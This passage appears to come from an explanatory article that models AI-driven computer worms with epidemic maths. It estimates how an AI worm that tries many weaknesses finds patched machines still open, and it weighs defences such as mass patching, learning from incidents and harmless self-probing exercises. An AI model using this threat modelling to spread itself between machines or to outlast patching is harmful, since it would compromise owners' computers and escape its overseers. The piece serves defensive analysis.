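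### New flaws in patched machines

Guan and colleagues stress that an AI worm that meets a patched flaw can look for another way in. Suppose a computer has ten possible weaknesses, such as missing patches, weak passwords and bad settings, and there is a 90% chance that its owner has fixed any given one. If the fixes are independent, the computer still has at least one opening about 65% of the time. A conventional worm that uses only one of the weaknesses would find it open 10% of the time.

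This raises R on release, because V is larger than patching figures suggest and patched machines can return to the pool. It also weakens the case that suppression is the cause. If most machines stay open to an AI attacker even after their owners respond to an attack, attacks remove few machines from the pool, so suppressing attacks adds few. In the extreme case, an infected machine would be just as vulnerable after repair, and the threat would return without overshoot, like an infection that leaves no immunity.

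### Repairing millions of machines at once

Vaccinating a country takes months, while a large software company can send an update to millions of machines in days. Defenders who noticed a rebound early could therefore reduce the number of vulnerable machines while it was still under way, which makes a large peak much less likely. Guan and colleagues suggest using their worm's methods to find and patch weaknesses before an attacker does.

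The effect of a single repair campaign would not last, however. If defenders repaired 60% of the 1.84 million machines in the pool after four years of suppression, R would drop from 2.3 to about 0.9. With arrivals and ordinary repairs unchanged, the pool would be back above 800,000 within six weeks. That might be long enough to remove the active copies, but lasting protection would require a permanently higher h or fewer arrivals. Automatic updates also wouldn't reach the old and unsupported machines that make up the most persistent part of the pool.

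Defenders can also learn from each incident. A report on one attack can lead thousands of organisations to change their settings, even if most were never attacked. In the stock model, this means each attack prompts more repairs. That reduces the danger while incidents are occurring and in the years soon after, but it also means more protection could fade during a long suppression, because defenders would have no new incidents to learn from.

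Defenders could learn some of those lessons from exercises instead, by letting a harmless program probe their own networks and then repairing whatever it gets into, much as a vaccine gives immunity without the disease. If these tests prompted as many repairs as real attacks would, the pool in the example would stay at 800,000 however long suppression lasted, and R on release would be 1 unless the AI had improved.
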